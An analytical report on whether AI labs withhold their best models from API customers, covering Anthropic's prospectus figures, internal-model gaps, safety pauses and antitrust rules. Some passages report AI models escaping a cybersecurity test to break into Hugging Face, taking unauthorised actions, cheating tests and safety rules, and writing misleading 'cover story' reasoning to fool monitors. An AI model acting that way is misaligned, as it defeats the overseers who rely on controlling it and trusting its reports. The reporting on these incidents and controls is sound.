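With the Enterprise plan, the contract-review company could learn that a bug in its software lets one law firm open another's documents, and it could get code to fix the bug. But its programmers could not send their own instructions to Mythos 5, such as a request for a working attack, and the company could not build the model into its own product. It would have product-only access, even though its bill would look like one for an API.

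To limit misuse, Anthropic fixes the task in advance and controls the output. Someone who had obtained another company's code could still submit it and find its weaknesses, although writing the attack would take more work.

Claude Security shows that Kantrowitz's arrangement is practical. A lab can charge for what a model does without letting customers use the model directly, and this gives the lab a commercial advantage. The result is the imbalance The Information described. A company that sells a competing code scanner and isn't approved to use Mythos 5 would have to rely on another lab's model or on Fable 5, which Anthropic has deliberately weakened for this kind of work.

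The evidence still suggests that Anthropic set the limit for safety reasons. It sold Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone for other purposes, and used the closed arrangement in one of the fields where it had warned of danger. A lab trying to maximise profit would more likely have started with Claude Code or Claude Design, which have many more potential users.

Anthropic had also tried to sell the restricted models more widely. The expansion that the White House opposed in the spring would have extended Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to roughly 120, according to the Generative AI Newsletter. Anthropic later let approved security teams use Mythos 5.2 directly. It would have had little reason to do so if it mainly wanted to protect Claude Security from competitors.

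## August to November 2026: the revenue that withholding would put at risk

Revenue may explain why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor. In autumn 2026, outsiders could finally estimate how much revenue a lab would risk by closing its API. On 26 October, Anthropic published a prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, and on 2 November it added third-quarter results. OpenAI had not published comparable accounts, so estimates of its revenue rely on press reports.

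### What Anthropic earns, and from whom

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the three months to 30 September, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. The company made a net loss of $23.3 billion in the same quarter. But most of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The operating figures are a better guide to the business:

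| 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating result | $974m profit | $567m loss |
| Operating margin without share-based pay and donation charges | 19% | 15% |
| Revenue per dollar spent on computing and infrastructure | $2.08 | $1.72 |

Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought growth had slowed partly because people disliked several versions of Claude Opus, Fable came with unpopular data retention rules, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If that is right, Anthropic's customers move quickly when a competitor sells something better, and many would probably leave if Anthropic stopped selling its best model.

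Published figures split Anthropic's revenue by type of billing, not between the API and its own products. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, usage charges brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion.

Usage charges include more than API sales. On the Claude Enterprise plan, a company pays for each seat, plus API rates for what its employees do with Claude, so the API's share of revenue is probably below 79%, perhaps far below. Big Technology was vaguer in July, describing Anthropic's business as a strong mix of API sales and products. Claude Code's revenue had passed $2.5 billion a year by February, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. That was about 13% of Anthropic's revenue at its first-quarter pace, but Claude Code is only one of the products.

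Large customers provide most of Anthropic's revenue. About 11,900 of them spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September and contributed 74% of revenue. Two customers provided around a fifth of revenue in the first half of the year, or roughly $3.3 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*. Over nine months the five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue, and none provided more than a tenth. Few customers have long commitments to Anthropic. At the end of September, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than Anthropic's revenue for that quarter.

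The prospectus has 94 pages on risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picked out five, including the end of humanity and the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Sacra lists some that are more relevant to model access: stronger safeguards can limit or delay releases, and big customers can switch models or spend less.

Anthropic also estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5–7% of revenue over the nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Its terms forbid building competing products, though the estimate does not show how many customers broke that rule. Strict enforcement would be expensive, which may help explain why Anthropic has been lenient.

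Anthropic already loses some sales by competing with its customers. In November, *Forbes* reported that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, had moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. Spellbook moved that spending even though Anthropic had not refused to sell it anything.

### What OpenAI earns

Bloomberg put OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion in August, according to Fortune (2026). A figure of $70 billion later circulated widely, until the *Financial Times* reported in October that the true figure was closer to $50 billion. As Patience explained, annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and labs do not all count it the same way. These totals include revenue from ChatGPT and do not show how much OpenAI earns from its API.

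OpenAI's revenue is also hard to compare with Anthropic's. When a customer buys a dollar's worth of tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share, about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic would therefore report more revenue than OpenAI from the same sales.

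### How much product sales would have to grow

Suppose Anthropic had kept its newest model out of the API for the whole third quarter. A rough calculation of how much more its own products would have had to earn needs five assumptions:

- Usage charges made up 79% of revenue in the third quarter, as they did over the nine months. That gives $13.4 billion from usage charges and $3.6 billion from subscriptions.
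- Three-quarters of the usage charges came from the API and the rest from Anthropic's own products. The API then earned $10.0 billion and the products $6.9 billion.
- The newest model earned 40% of the API revenue. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. Anthropic had several such models, and this calculation gives the newest one half of the 80%.
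- API customers took all the money they would have spent on the newest model to other suppliers, but spent as much as before on Anthropic's older models.
- A dollar of product revenue costs as much to earn as a dollar of API revenue.

Anthropic would then have lost $4.0 billion of API revenue in the quarter and would have needed 58% more product revenue to replace it.

The second and third assumptions are guesses, and the result depends heavily on both. The table shows how much product revenue would have to increase under other values. The last column is closer to what Kantrowitz described, because competitors would have to use the previous generation of models.

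| Share of usage charges that comes from the API | Anthropic withholds its newest model (40% of API revenue) | Anthropic withholds all models from the past six months (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 52% |
| 75% | 58% | 116% |
| 100% | 150% | 301% |

The 58% increase would have to come on top of the growth Anthropic's products already had while it sold the same models through the API, so it would be a large increase even for a company whose total revenue grew 47% in a quarter. It would also have to come quickly, because open-weight models were three or four months behind the best closed ones on most measures, and OpenAI was closer than that.

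*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people who use Claude Enterprise for work other than coding bring in less than $75 a month each on average. Anthropic would need at least 18 million more of them to earn $4.0 billion in a quarter. By comparison, Deloitte, one of its biggest corporate users, has made Claude available to about 470,000 employees. A coding product would need fewer new users because programmers use far more tokens.

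The cost could be lower than calculated. If half the lost spending went to Anthropic's older models instead of to competitors, product revenue would have to rise by only 29%. Anthropic also pays cloud companies a share of what it earns through them, so it could replace those sales with a smaller amount of direct revenue. But a customer that switches to OpenAI for its hardest tasks may move its easier ones too. Spellbook shifted much of its spending even though it could still buy every generally available Claude model.

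### Cheaper models and wider sales

In 2026 the labs were mostly trying to sell more through their APIs. In June, Sam Altman called the cost of AI a "huge issue" for customers and was reportedly considering drastic price cuts, according to a Bloomberg column carried by Advisor Perspectives. *A Change in AI Strategy* (Tunguz, 2026) notes that OpenAI later cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by more than 80%. At that price, customers would have to use more than five times as many tokens for OpenAI to earn the same revenue from the model.

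In the week ending 18 August, Luna ranked third by tokens on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. But Luna was not OpenAI's best model, and a lab could sell a cheap model in large quantities while keeping its strongest one for its own products.

Anthropic also lowered its prices. Cuts on new versions of its models, together with negotiated discounts, reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5.

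OpenAI also agreed with Baseten, a company that runs AI models for businesses, to resell other developers' open-weight models. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, argued that reselling earns a lab a fee without the cost of running the models, and keeps customers who would otherwise leave for a cheaper model. The agreement suggests that OpenAI wants developers to keep buying through it, but does not commit OpenAI to offering them its best model.

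Google's new agent for office work chooses between Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for each task, based on quality and cost. Patience thought this let Google compete for customers without proving that Gemini was the best model. Anthropic therefore supplies a model for a product that competes with its own, as it does with Cursor. If Anthropic withheld its next model, the agent would be worse at any task for which it would have chosen that model, but Google could use Gemini instead.

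The new top models are the most direct test of the essay's prediction. Nearly all of them, including Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, went on sale by the token. Meta's Muse Wonder Full was the main exception.

### Demand moves towards smaller models

Ramp, a company that handles business spending, tracks how its customers use AI. Its data, which Tunguz cited, show that frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to the mid-40s as companies switched to smaller, cheaper models. Among the 1% of companies that spend most on AI, spending per employee fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205 a month.

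While frontier models' share fell, customers used 50% more tokens than in July, at prices 41% lower. If those two figures cover the same purchases, spending fell by roughly a tenth. Frontier models probably processed more tokens than before, because 45% of the larger total is more than 53% of the smaller one. Ramp's data covers only its own customers, and Anthropic's revenue grew strongly over the summer, so the drop in spending may not apply to the whole market.

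Tunguz concluded that models had become a commodity and that labs should compete for volume. His evidence was OpenAI's apparent surge to about $70 billion in annualised revenue, which he credited partly to its price cuts. The later figure of about $50 billion makes that surge look much smaller.

Weaker demand for frontier models means a lab would lose less API revenue by withholding its best model, because customers already use cheaper models for more of their work. But keeping the best model for its own products would also win the lab fewer customers for them, since many buyers are satisfied with a less capable model.

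### Reasons to favour products

Boris Cherny told Kantrowitz in May that Anthropic's own products were becoming more important. They may also keep customers longer. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimated that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, whereas companies that have built Claude Code into their software testing and compliance rules cannot easily replace it. As products bring in more of the revenue, a lab has less to lose by closing its API. In the calculation above, Anthropic would need 58% more product revenue if the API accounted for three-quarters of usage charges, but only 26% if it accounted for half.

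Computing costs add to the pressure for higher margins. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, about half of its spending on computing and infrastructure. A lab that pays extra for every additional computer has good reason to reserve its most expensive model for the customers who pay the most, who may be users of its own products.

Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895.4 billion in the coming years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. It must pay $69.8 billion of this in the twelve months after September, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could keep paying for a while even if growth stopped.

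These contracts could eventually make withholding less attractive. Anthropic expects long-term capacity to replace its expensive short-term capacity, and it will have to pay for most of the long-term capacity whether or not anyone uses it. Once a lab has more capacity than its own products need, selling the rest through an API brings in money at little extra cost.

Kantrowitz thought financial pressure might push the labs towards withholding their best models, but new shareholders at Anthropic would have little power to insist on it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a separate trust chooses a majority of the board. The founders could therefore keep the API open or close it regardless of investors' wishes.

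## September to December 2026: stronger models kept inside the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling new models through autumn 2026, but also had stronger ones that no customer could use. The internal-public gap is the difference between the best model a lab uses itself and the best one it offers the public. Labs don't publish figures for this gap, but their launch posts, safety notices and mathematical results contain some of the dates needed to estimate it.

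### Astra's path to the API

The best-documented case is OpenAI's Astra. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which the company posted on 1 August, announced new results on ten problems that had resisted progress for at least a decade. An internal version of Astra found the arguments. The tokens it used would have cost about $2,000 at the API rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's top public model, so a huge computing budget does not explain the results. Staff also used Astra to write up the arguments and translate them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. To do this before the 1 August post, they must have had the model by July.

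OpenAI had at least one other unreleased model stronger than Sol. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gizmodo quoted OpenAI's statement that these included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI has since said Astra was not involved.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model at that level as one that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also planned to slow Astra's development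 until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

These precautions took time and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. OpenAI also paused its largest training run and restarted it on 28 August.

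On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra turned these flaws into working attacks much more often than Sol did, using far fewer tokens, and also found two previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI judged that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model.

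OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to ChatGPT subscribers and API customers within days. Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that business customers and subscribers on the $100 and $200 plans began getting it the next day. OpenAI charged API customers $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic charged for Fable 5.

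Astra is a strong counterexample to the idea that labs are looking for reasons to keep their best models. Its Critical rating gave OpenAI a very good excuse to withhold it, but OpenAI still put the model on general sale about four weeks after its first warning.

OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. The published cybersecurity scores came from the version with those functions, so most customers bought a version that was weaker at cybersecurity than the one OpenAI had tested.

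The safeguards also work slightly better for users of OpenAI's own products. If the monitoring system pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. If the contract-review company ran an overnight comparison of a thousand contracts and the monitor wrongly flagged one step, the job would fail. A lawyer doing the same work in ChatGPT might only have to approve the step in the morning. OpenAI probably had a technical reason for the difference, since it controls the interface in ChatGPT but not in other companies' software. Even so, a safety measure like this can favour a lab's own products without anyone intending it to.

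### The models behind the autumn's mathematics

Another unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematics problems, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026). This result does not show how much better the model was than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. To find out, somebody would have to give Astra the same problems. Standard tests would not help much, because Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. A better model could score at most two percentage points higher.

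Anthropic's evidence also comes from mathematics. In August an employee asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected to the prime numbers. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the function's zeros, the points at which its value is zero, lie where the conjecture predicts. The previous best figure was 41.6%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) added that the company did not expect these techniques to lead to a full proof.

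In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that the community that maintains Lean had verified it. Mills identified the model as an unreleased research version of Claude. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a mathematical result, to 16 November.

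Alpöge's contribution makes it harder to tell how far this model was ahead of Fable 5.2. He had the idea of combining two approaches and guided Claude to the right setting, before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. An expert with Fable 5.2 and the same computing time might have made some of the same progress. Claude's August result is easier to attribute to the model itself, because Claude was given little more than a request to try.

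The proof surprised people who had access only to the public models. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and shortly before the announcement they still expected one around 2035. Mowshowitz cautioned that many of them don't update their forecasts often, but he doubted that their real expectations were close to 2026.

### How long is the gap?

The known dates allow rough estimates of how long each lab had a model before outside developers could buy it:

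| Model | Earliest known internal use | General sale through the API | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | 9 June, as Fable 5 | 15 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 1 August | Early September | About 5 weeks or more |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By 6 October, if it produced the result announced that day | Not by 24 November | At least 7 weeks |
| Research version of Claude | By 10 August | Not by 24 November | At least 15 weeks, if the August and November versions were the same |

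The first row treats Fable 5 as the public version of Mythos Preview because Anthropic described the two as the same class of model. The last two rows rely on Axios, which still called the models unreleased on 24 November. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6.2 Astra by then, so its mathematics model was probably a different model.

These gaps of roughly one to four months are about as long as the gaps between competing labs. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American frontier labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". A lab's private model therefore gives it a clearer advantage over its API customers than over other labs, which probably have private models of about the same strength.

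But the number of weeks can overstate what customers are missing. A research version may be too slow or expensive to sell, and a model that excels at number theory may be little better than Fable 5.2 at reading contracts.

### What insiders told Axios

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Many employees no longer believed that was possible.

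The insiders described two main problems with controlling the models. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at cheating to pass them, including by getting around safety rules. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than humans "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

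People inside and outside the companies were therefore debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought researchers could solve the control problems. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Some people proposed a middle way, in which the labs would keep their strongest models in-house and outsiders would benefit from them through products for office work, science, mathematics and other fields. Kantrowitz had described this arrangement, product-only access, in July, but these people wanted it as a way to limit danger.

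OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That was consistent with Altman's prediction in early September, in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, that progress on safety would set OpenAI's pace from then on. He also said the company did not want "to suck up all value" in the economy.

Anthropic's spokesperson was more critical of the idea that a lab could solve the problem by withholding a model. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," the spokesperson said, adding that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. The Hugging Face break-in, which began with an internal test, supports this. Restricting a model to employees makes it harder for criminals to misuse, but does not stop it from doing damage by itself.

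The sources were anonymous, and Axios published no test results showing how much stronger the models were. "Many employees" could mean a small minority of the staff at two large companies. Still, neither company disputed that the stronger models existed in the replies Axios quoted.

Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits over safety by releasing dangerous models. Kantrowitz, by contrast, expected the profit motive to make labs keep their models. The employees evidently thought selling was still the profitable choice, which fits the revenue figures in Anthropic's prospectus.

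### Anthropic's pauses

Six days after the Axios report, Amodei announced several voluntary restrictions in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They affect different stages of a model's life, and some news coverage confused them:

| Stage | What Anthropic did | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training (pretraining) | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks | January, or later if Amodei is not satisfied with progress on safety and security |
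| Internal use | Limited the use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls | Amodei gave no date |
| Research to improve future models | Will wait before using each new model that advances the frontier | 14 days after training |
| General release | Paused the release of new frontier models | When its misuse classifiers are good enough |

Anthropic paused the release of new models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Johnson reports that Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, which monitor how people use a model and try to detect harmful requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause applies only to new models, so customers can still buy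 Fable 5.2.

Anthropic had different reasons for the six-week delay. It wanted time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment, which means making it behave as its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. However, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had paused some training for several weeks after incidents in July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

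Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If a new model's peak earnings last about four months, as in the earlier estimate for Fable 5, Anthropic would lose about a third of that period by launching six weeks late. The loss would be smaller if OpenAI and Google slowed down too.

The effect on AI progress looks much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thought this slightly underestimated the effect. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic applied it to every new model as AI took over more of the research. It would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks,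 and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. (Amodei also proposed a longer waiting period as part of new legislation.)

The pauses are a change from Anthropic's position earlier in 2026. When it dropped a promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds, it argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused and less careful ones carried on, PC Gamer reported. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he now wanted to slow down because AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and work on preventing harm needed time to keep up.

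### Safety or profit?

Kantrowitz's scenario and Anthropic's pause both leave API customers without the newest model. In Kantrowitz's scenario, users of the lab's own products still get it. As Amodei describes the pause, new frontier models are not on general release at all, so Claude Code subscribers also have to wait. Anthropic earns nothing directly from a model it does not sell in any form.

The idea in the Axios report is harder to distinguish from Kantrowitz's. A lab that put its best model only into products could honestly give safety as its reason and still take customers from the companies it refused to supply. The range of tasks the product allowed would then be important evidence of the lab's motive. A narrow product, such as the code scanner in Claude Security, can prevent many kinds of misuse because the lab chooses the task. A general coding agent or chatbot lets people ask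 for almost anything, so offering the model there while closing the API would do much less for safety. A lab would also have the most to gain commercially from these general products.

Restrictions on a lab's own staff also help show why it is withholding a model. A lab that withheld a model for profit would want its employees to use it as much as possible. But OpenAI stopped a limited internal trial of a model designed for long tasks after noticing failures that earlier tests had missed, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Anthropic's limits on internal use also suggest a real concern about safety. This evidence is not conclusive, because a lab has a selfish interest in preventing a model from damaging its own computers.

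Internal restrictions can also be much shorter than external ones. Under Anthropic's rules, its researchers could start using a new model to develop the next one after 14 days, while customers might wait for months. Anthropic's advantage over its customers would grow during that wait, even if it had paused the release purely for safety. The length of a delay alone is therefore weak evidence of the motive.

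Anthropic's stated condition for ending the pause is more informative because readers can compare it with what the company does later. If the classifiers improve and Anthropic promptly sells the model through its API, as OpenAI did with Astra, the safety explanation will look right. If it instead puts the model into Claude Code and keeps the API closed, it will need a new explanation. But Amodei named no score the classifiers must reach, and Anthropic decides when they are good enough.

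Outside evaluators could make that decision easier to check. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access to its models similar to what employees have. They might be able to see whether staff follow the internal limits and whether the classifiers really fall short. Their findings would help other outsiders only if the evaluators were free to publish them.

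A lab that gives up a lot of money for a safety measure is also more likely to mean it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought Anthropic only sometimes did the right thing when it required a sacrifice, and that circumstances sometimes left it little choice in ways outsiders could not easily see. A shortage of computing capacity could be one such circumstance, since a lab that has to rent expensive computers at short notice loses less by postponing a launch.

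Even complete information might not separate Anthropic's commercial motives from its safety motives. Amodei argues that the company can persuade competitors to adopt safer practices by setting an example, and that this works better when Anthropic is in the lead. On that view, protecting Anthropic's commercial position also helps make AI safer, and an executive could sincerely support a decision for both reasons.

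## Proposed rules on selling and withholding models

As of early December 2026, no US law clearly required a lab to sell its best model or offer competitors the same terms as other customers. Some policy researchers want labs to treat all customers equally. Other proposals would limit how a lab uses a new model internally. Most of them would leave a lab free to do at least part of what Kantrowitz described.

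### Equal treatment for customers

In *AI Neutrality*, a January report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) proposed a rule based on net neutrality, which stops internet providers from favouring some websites over others. Under the rule, a lab that offers an API could not unreasonably discriminate between similar users in access, speed, price or quality of service. Those users would include the lab's own products and companies in which it has a financial interest. For example, the rule would stop OpenAI from giving Harvey, a legal software company that OpenAI's startup fund has invested in, better service than other makers of legal software.

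Labs could still charge more for faster service, as long as the price tiers did not discriminate unreasonably. They could also refuse criminals, hostile countries' AI projects, and uses that create fraud or security risks.

Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to pass the rule. The Federal Trade Commission could try to write it under its existing powers, but they expect companies would challenge it in court. Antitrust lawsuits would be slow and deal with one lab at a time. Labs have little reason to adopt the rule voluntarily. States might also be able to act, as California did on net neutrality in 2018.

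Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, made a similar case in May. Wheeler once chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone and internet companies. He and Ramzanali compared AI models to railways and telephone networks, which had to serve customers without discrimination. They also wanted to stop labs from using customers' data to copy the customers' products.

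Ramzanali and Rajan say the rule would have barred Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. The Cursor case is less clear, because OpenAI could have argued that SpaceX's record of breaking contracts set Cursor apart from other customers.

It is also unclear whether the rule would cover a model that a lab keeps for its own products. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer an API, so the rule would apply to them as companies, and a court might decide that reserving a new model for Claude Code discriminated against other coding tools. But if the court applied the rule to each model separately, a model without an API would have no outside customers for the lab to treat unfairly. The court's reading would determine, for example, whether Meta had to justify offering Muse Wonder Full only in Muse Code. A legislature that wanted to prevent withholding would need to say that the rule covers models a lab uses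 only in its own products.

Even a rule written that way would probably not apply to a model that only the lab's researchers use, because a contract-review company and a research team training the next model are not similar users.

A narrower rule could even encourage withholding. In the earlier example, the lab earned $140 million a month by selling to everyone except direct competitors, $100 million by selling to everyone and $80 million by closing its API. A neutrality rule would remove the first option, so the lab would sell to everyone. But if competition reduced what it collected from each of the 10 million customers from $10 to $7, selling to everyone would bring in only $70 million. The lab would earn more by closing the API, and both its competitors and hospitals would lose access.

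Brookings' March article *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) supported a ban on unreasonable discrimination but argued that one lab's refusal to sell would probably do little damage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had almost 90% of the business market at the end of 2025, might all refuse, but developers would still have cheap open-weight models from China. The article opposed banning labs from making applications, because labs have useful skills, and described action by Congress as unlikely.

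### When competition law requires a company to sell

American companies can usually choose their customers, even if they have a monopoly. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The company then ended the arrangement and refused to sell its competitor lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, which had given up sales and goodwill to weaken a competitor and had no normal business reason to do so.

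The Court limited this exception in *Trinko* (2004). A law firm complained that Verizon gave competing telephone companies poor access to its local network. The Court found no antitrust violation. Verizon had never sold this access voluntarily, and a 1996 law required it to do so. The Court also worried that forcing companies to share would discourage investment and leave judges to set prices and terms. *Trinko* is presumably the "famous Supreme Court decision" that Brookings cites as a reason to expect little help from current antitrust law.

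A federal appeals court applied these ideas to software in *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013). Microsoft had shown other developers how to use part of Windows 95, then withdrew support for it before launch. Novell, which owned the word processor WordPerfect, lost because it had not shown that Microsoft as a whole gave up short-term profit.

If Anthropic stopped selling Claude to makers of coding tools, a competitor that sued would first have to prove that Anthropic had monopoly power. Anthropic's share of business spending on models was 40% at the end of 2025, according to Menlo Ventures figures cited by Ramzanali and Rajan. American courts rarely find a monopoly at that level. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that labs can take turns as monopolists, each for a few months after a major release. That may describe the market well, but an antitrust case takes years, much longer than each lab's turn would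 last.

If the competitor got past this obstacle, it could point to years of profitable sales, as in *Aspen Skiing*, but it would also have to show that Anthropic was sacrificing profit to harm competitors. Anthropic could answer that it expected to earn more from Claude Code, or that it wanted to prevent distillation. The stronger the business case for Kantrowitz's strategy, the harder it would be to challenge under this test. It would be easier to accuse a lab of sacrificing profit if it needed 58% more product revenue just to break even, as in the earlier calculation for Anthropic.

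A lab that never sold a model would be in a stronger position, because *Trinko* gives courts little reason to order a company to start selling something it has kept to itself. The most likely case falls in between. If Anthropic kept selling Fable 5.2 but reserved its successor for Claude Code, a court would have to decide whether Anthropic had been selling one particular model or whatever model was its best at the time.

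An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models would be easier to challenge than one company's refusal to sell. US law is stricter about agreements between competitors, and challenging one does not require proof that either company has a monopoly.

European law is somewhat more favourable to customers, but it too applies only to dominant companies. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), a company that supplied the raw material for a tuberculosis drug decided to make the drug itself and stopped supplying a competing manufacturer. The European Court of Justice held that the company had abused its dominant position. A dominant lab that launched a legal product and then cut off the contract-review company would be doing much the same.

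*Bronner* (1998) set a demanding test for new access. An Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The court said the publisher would have to show that the network was indispensable, and that a refusal had no objective justification and was likely to eliminate all competition from the publisher in the newspaper market. The publisher failed the test because it could use the post, shops and kiosks instead. A company asking for a withheld model would probably fail too if it could buy a slightly weaker one.

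Later judgments narrowed the cases in which a customer must pass this test. In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), the court did not require proof that access was indispensable where telecommunications rules already required a company to give competitors access and it did so on unfair terms. A 2025 case concerned Google's refusal to make an electric-car charging app compatible with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps in cars. The court held that the app's developer did not have to prove access was indispensable, because Google had not built Android Auto only for its own use. Google could still refuse if compatibility would threaten security or was technically impossible.

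A lab's API also exists so that other companies can build on it. A dominant lab that closed its API to competitors could therefore face a serious case in Europe, though it might defend itself on security grounds. A model built only for the lab's own staff would look more like the delivery network in *Bronner*. If a model were available in Claude Code but not in the API, lawyers would argue over whether the platform is the model or the API as a whole.

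The European Union's Digital Markets Act bans large platforms from favouring their own products and from discriminating over access. But Ramzanali and Wheeler reported in May that the European Commission had decided not to extend the Act to generative AI services.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei proposed a legal limit on internal use in his essay of 30 November. He wanted to control recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. He objected to a model building its successor without human involvement or understanding, which he thought might soon be possible, but not to labs using AI to filter data and make chips run more efficiently, as they have for years.

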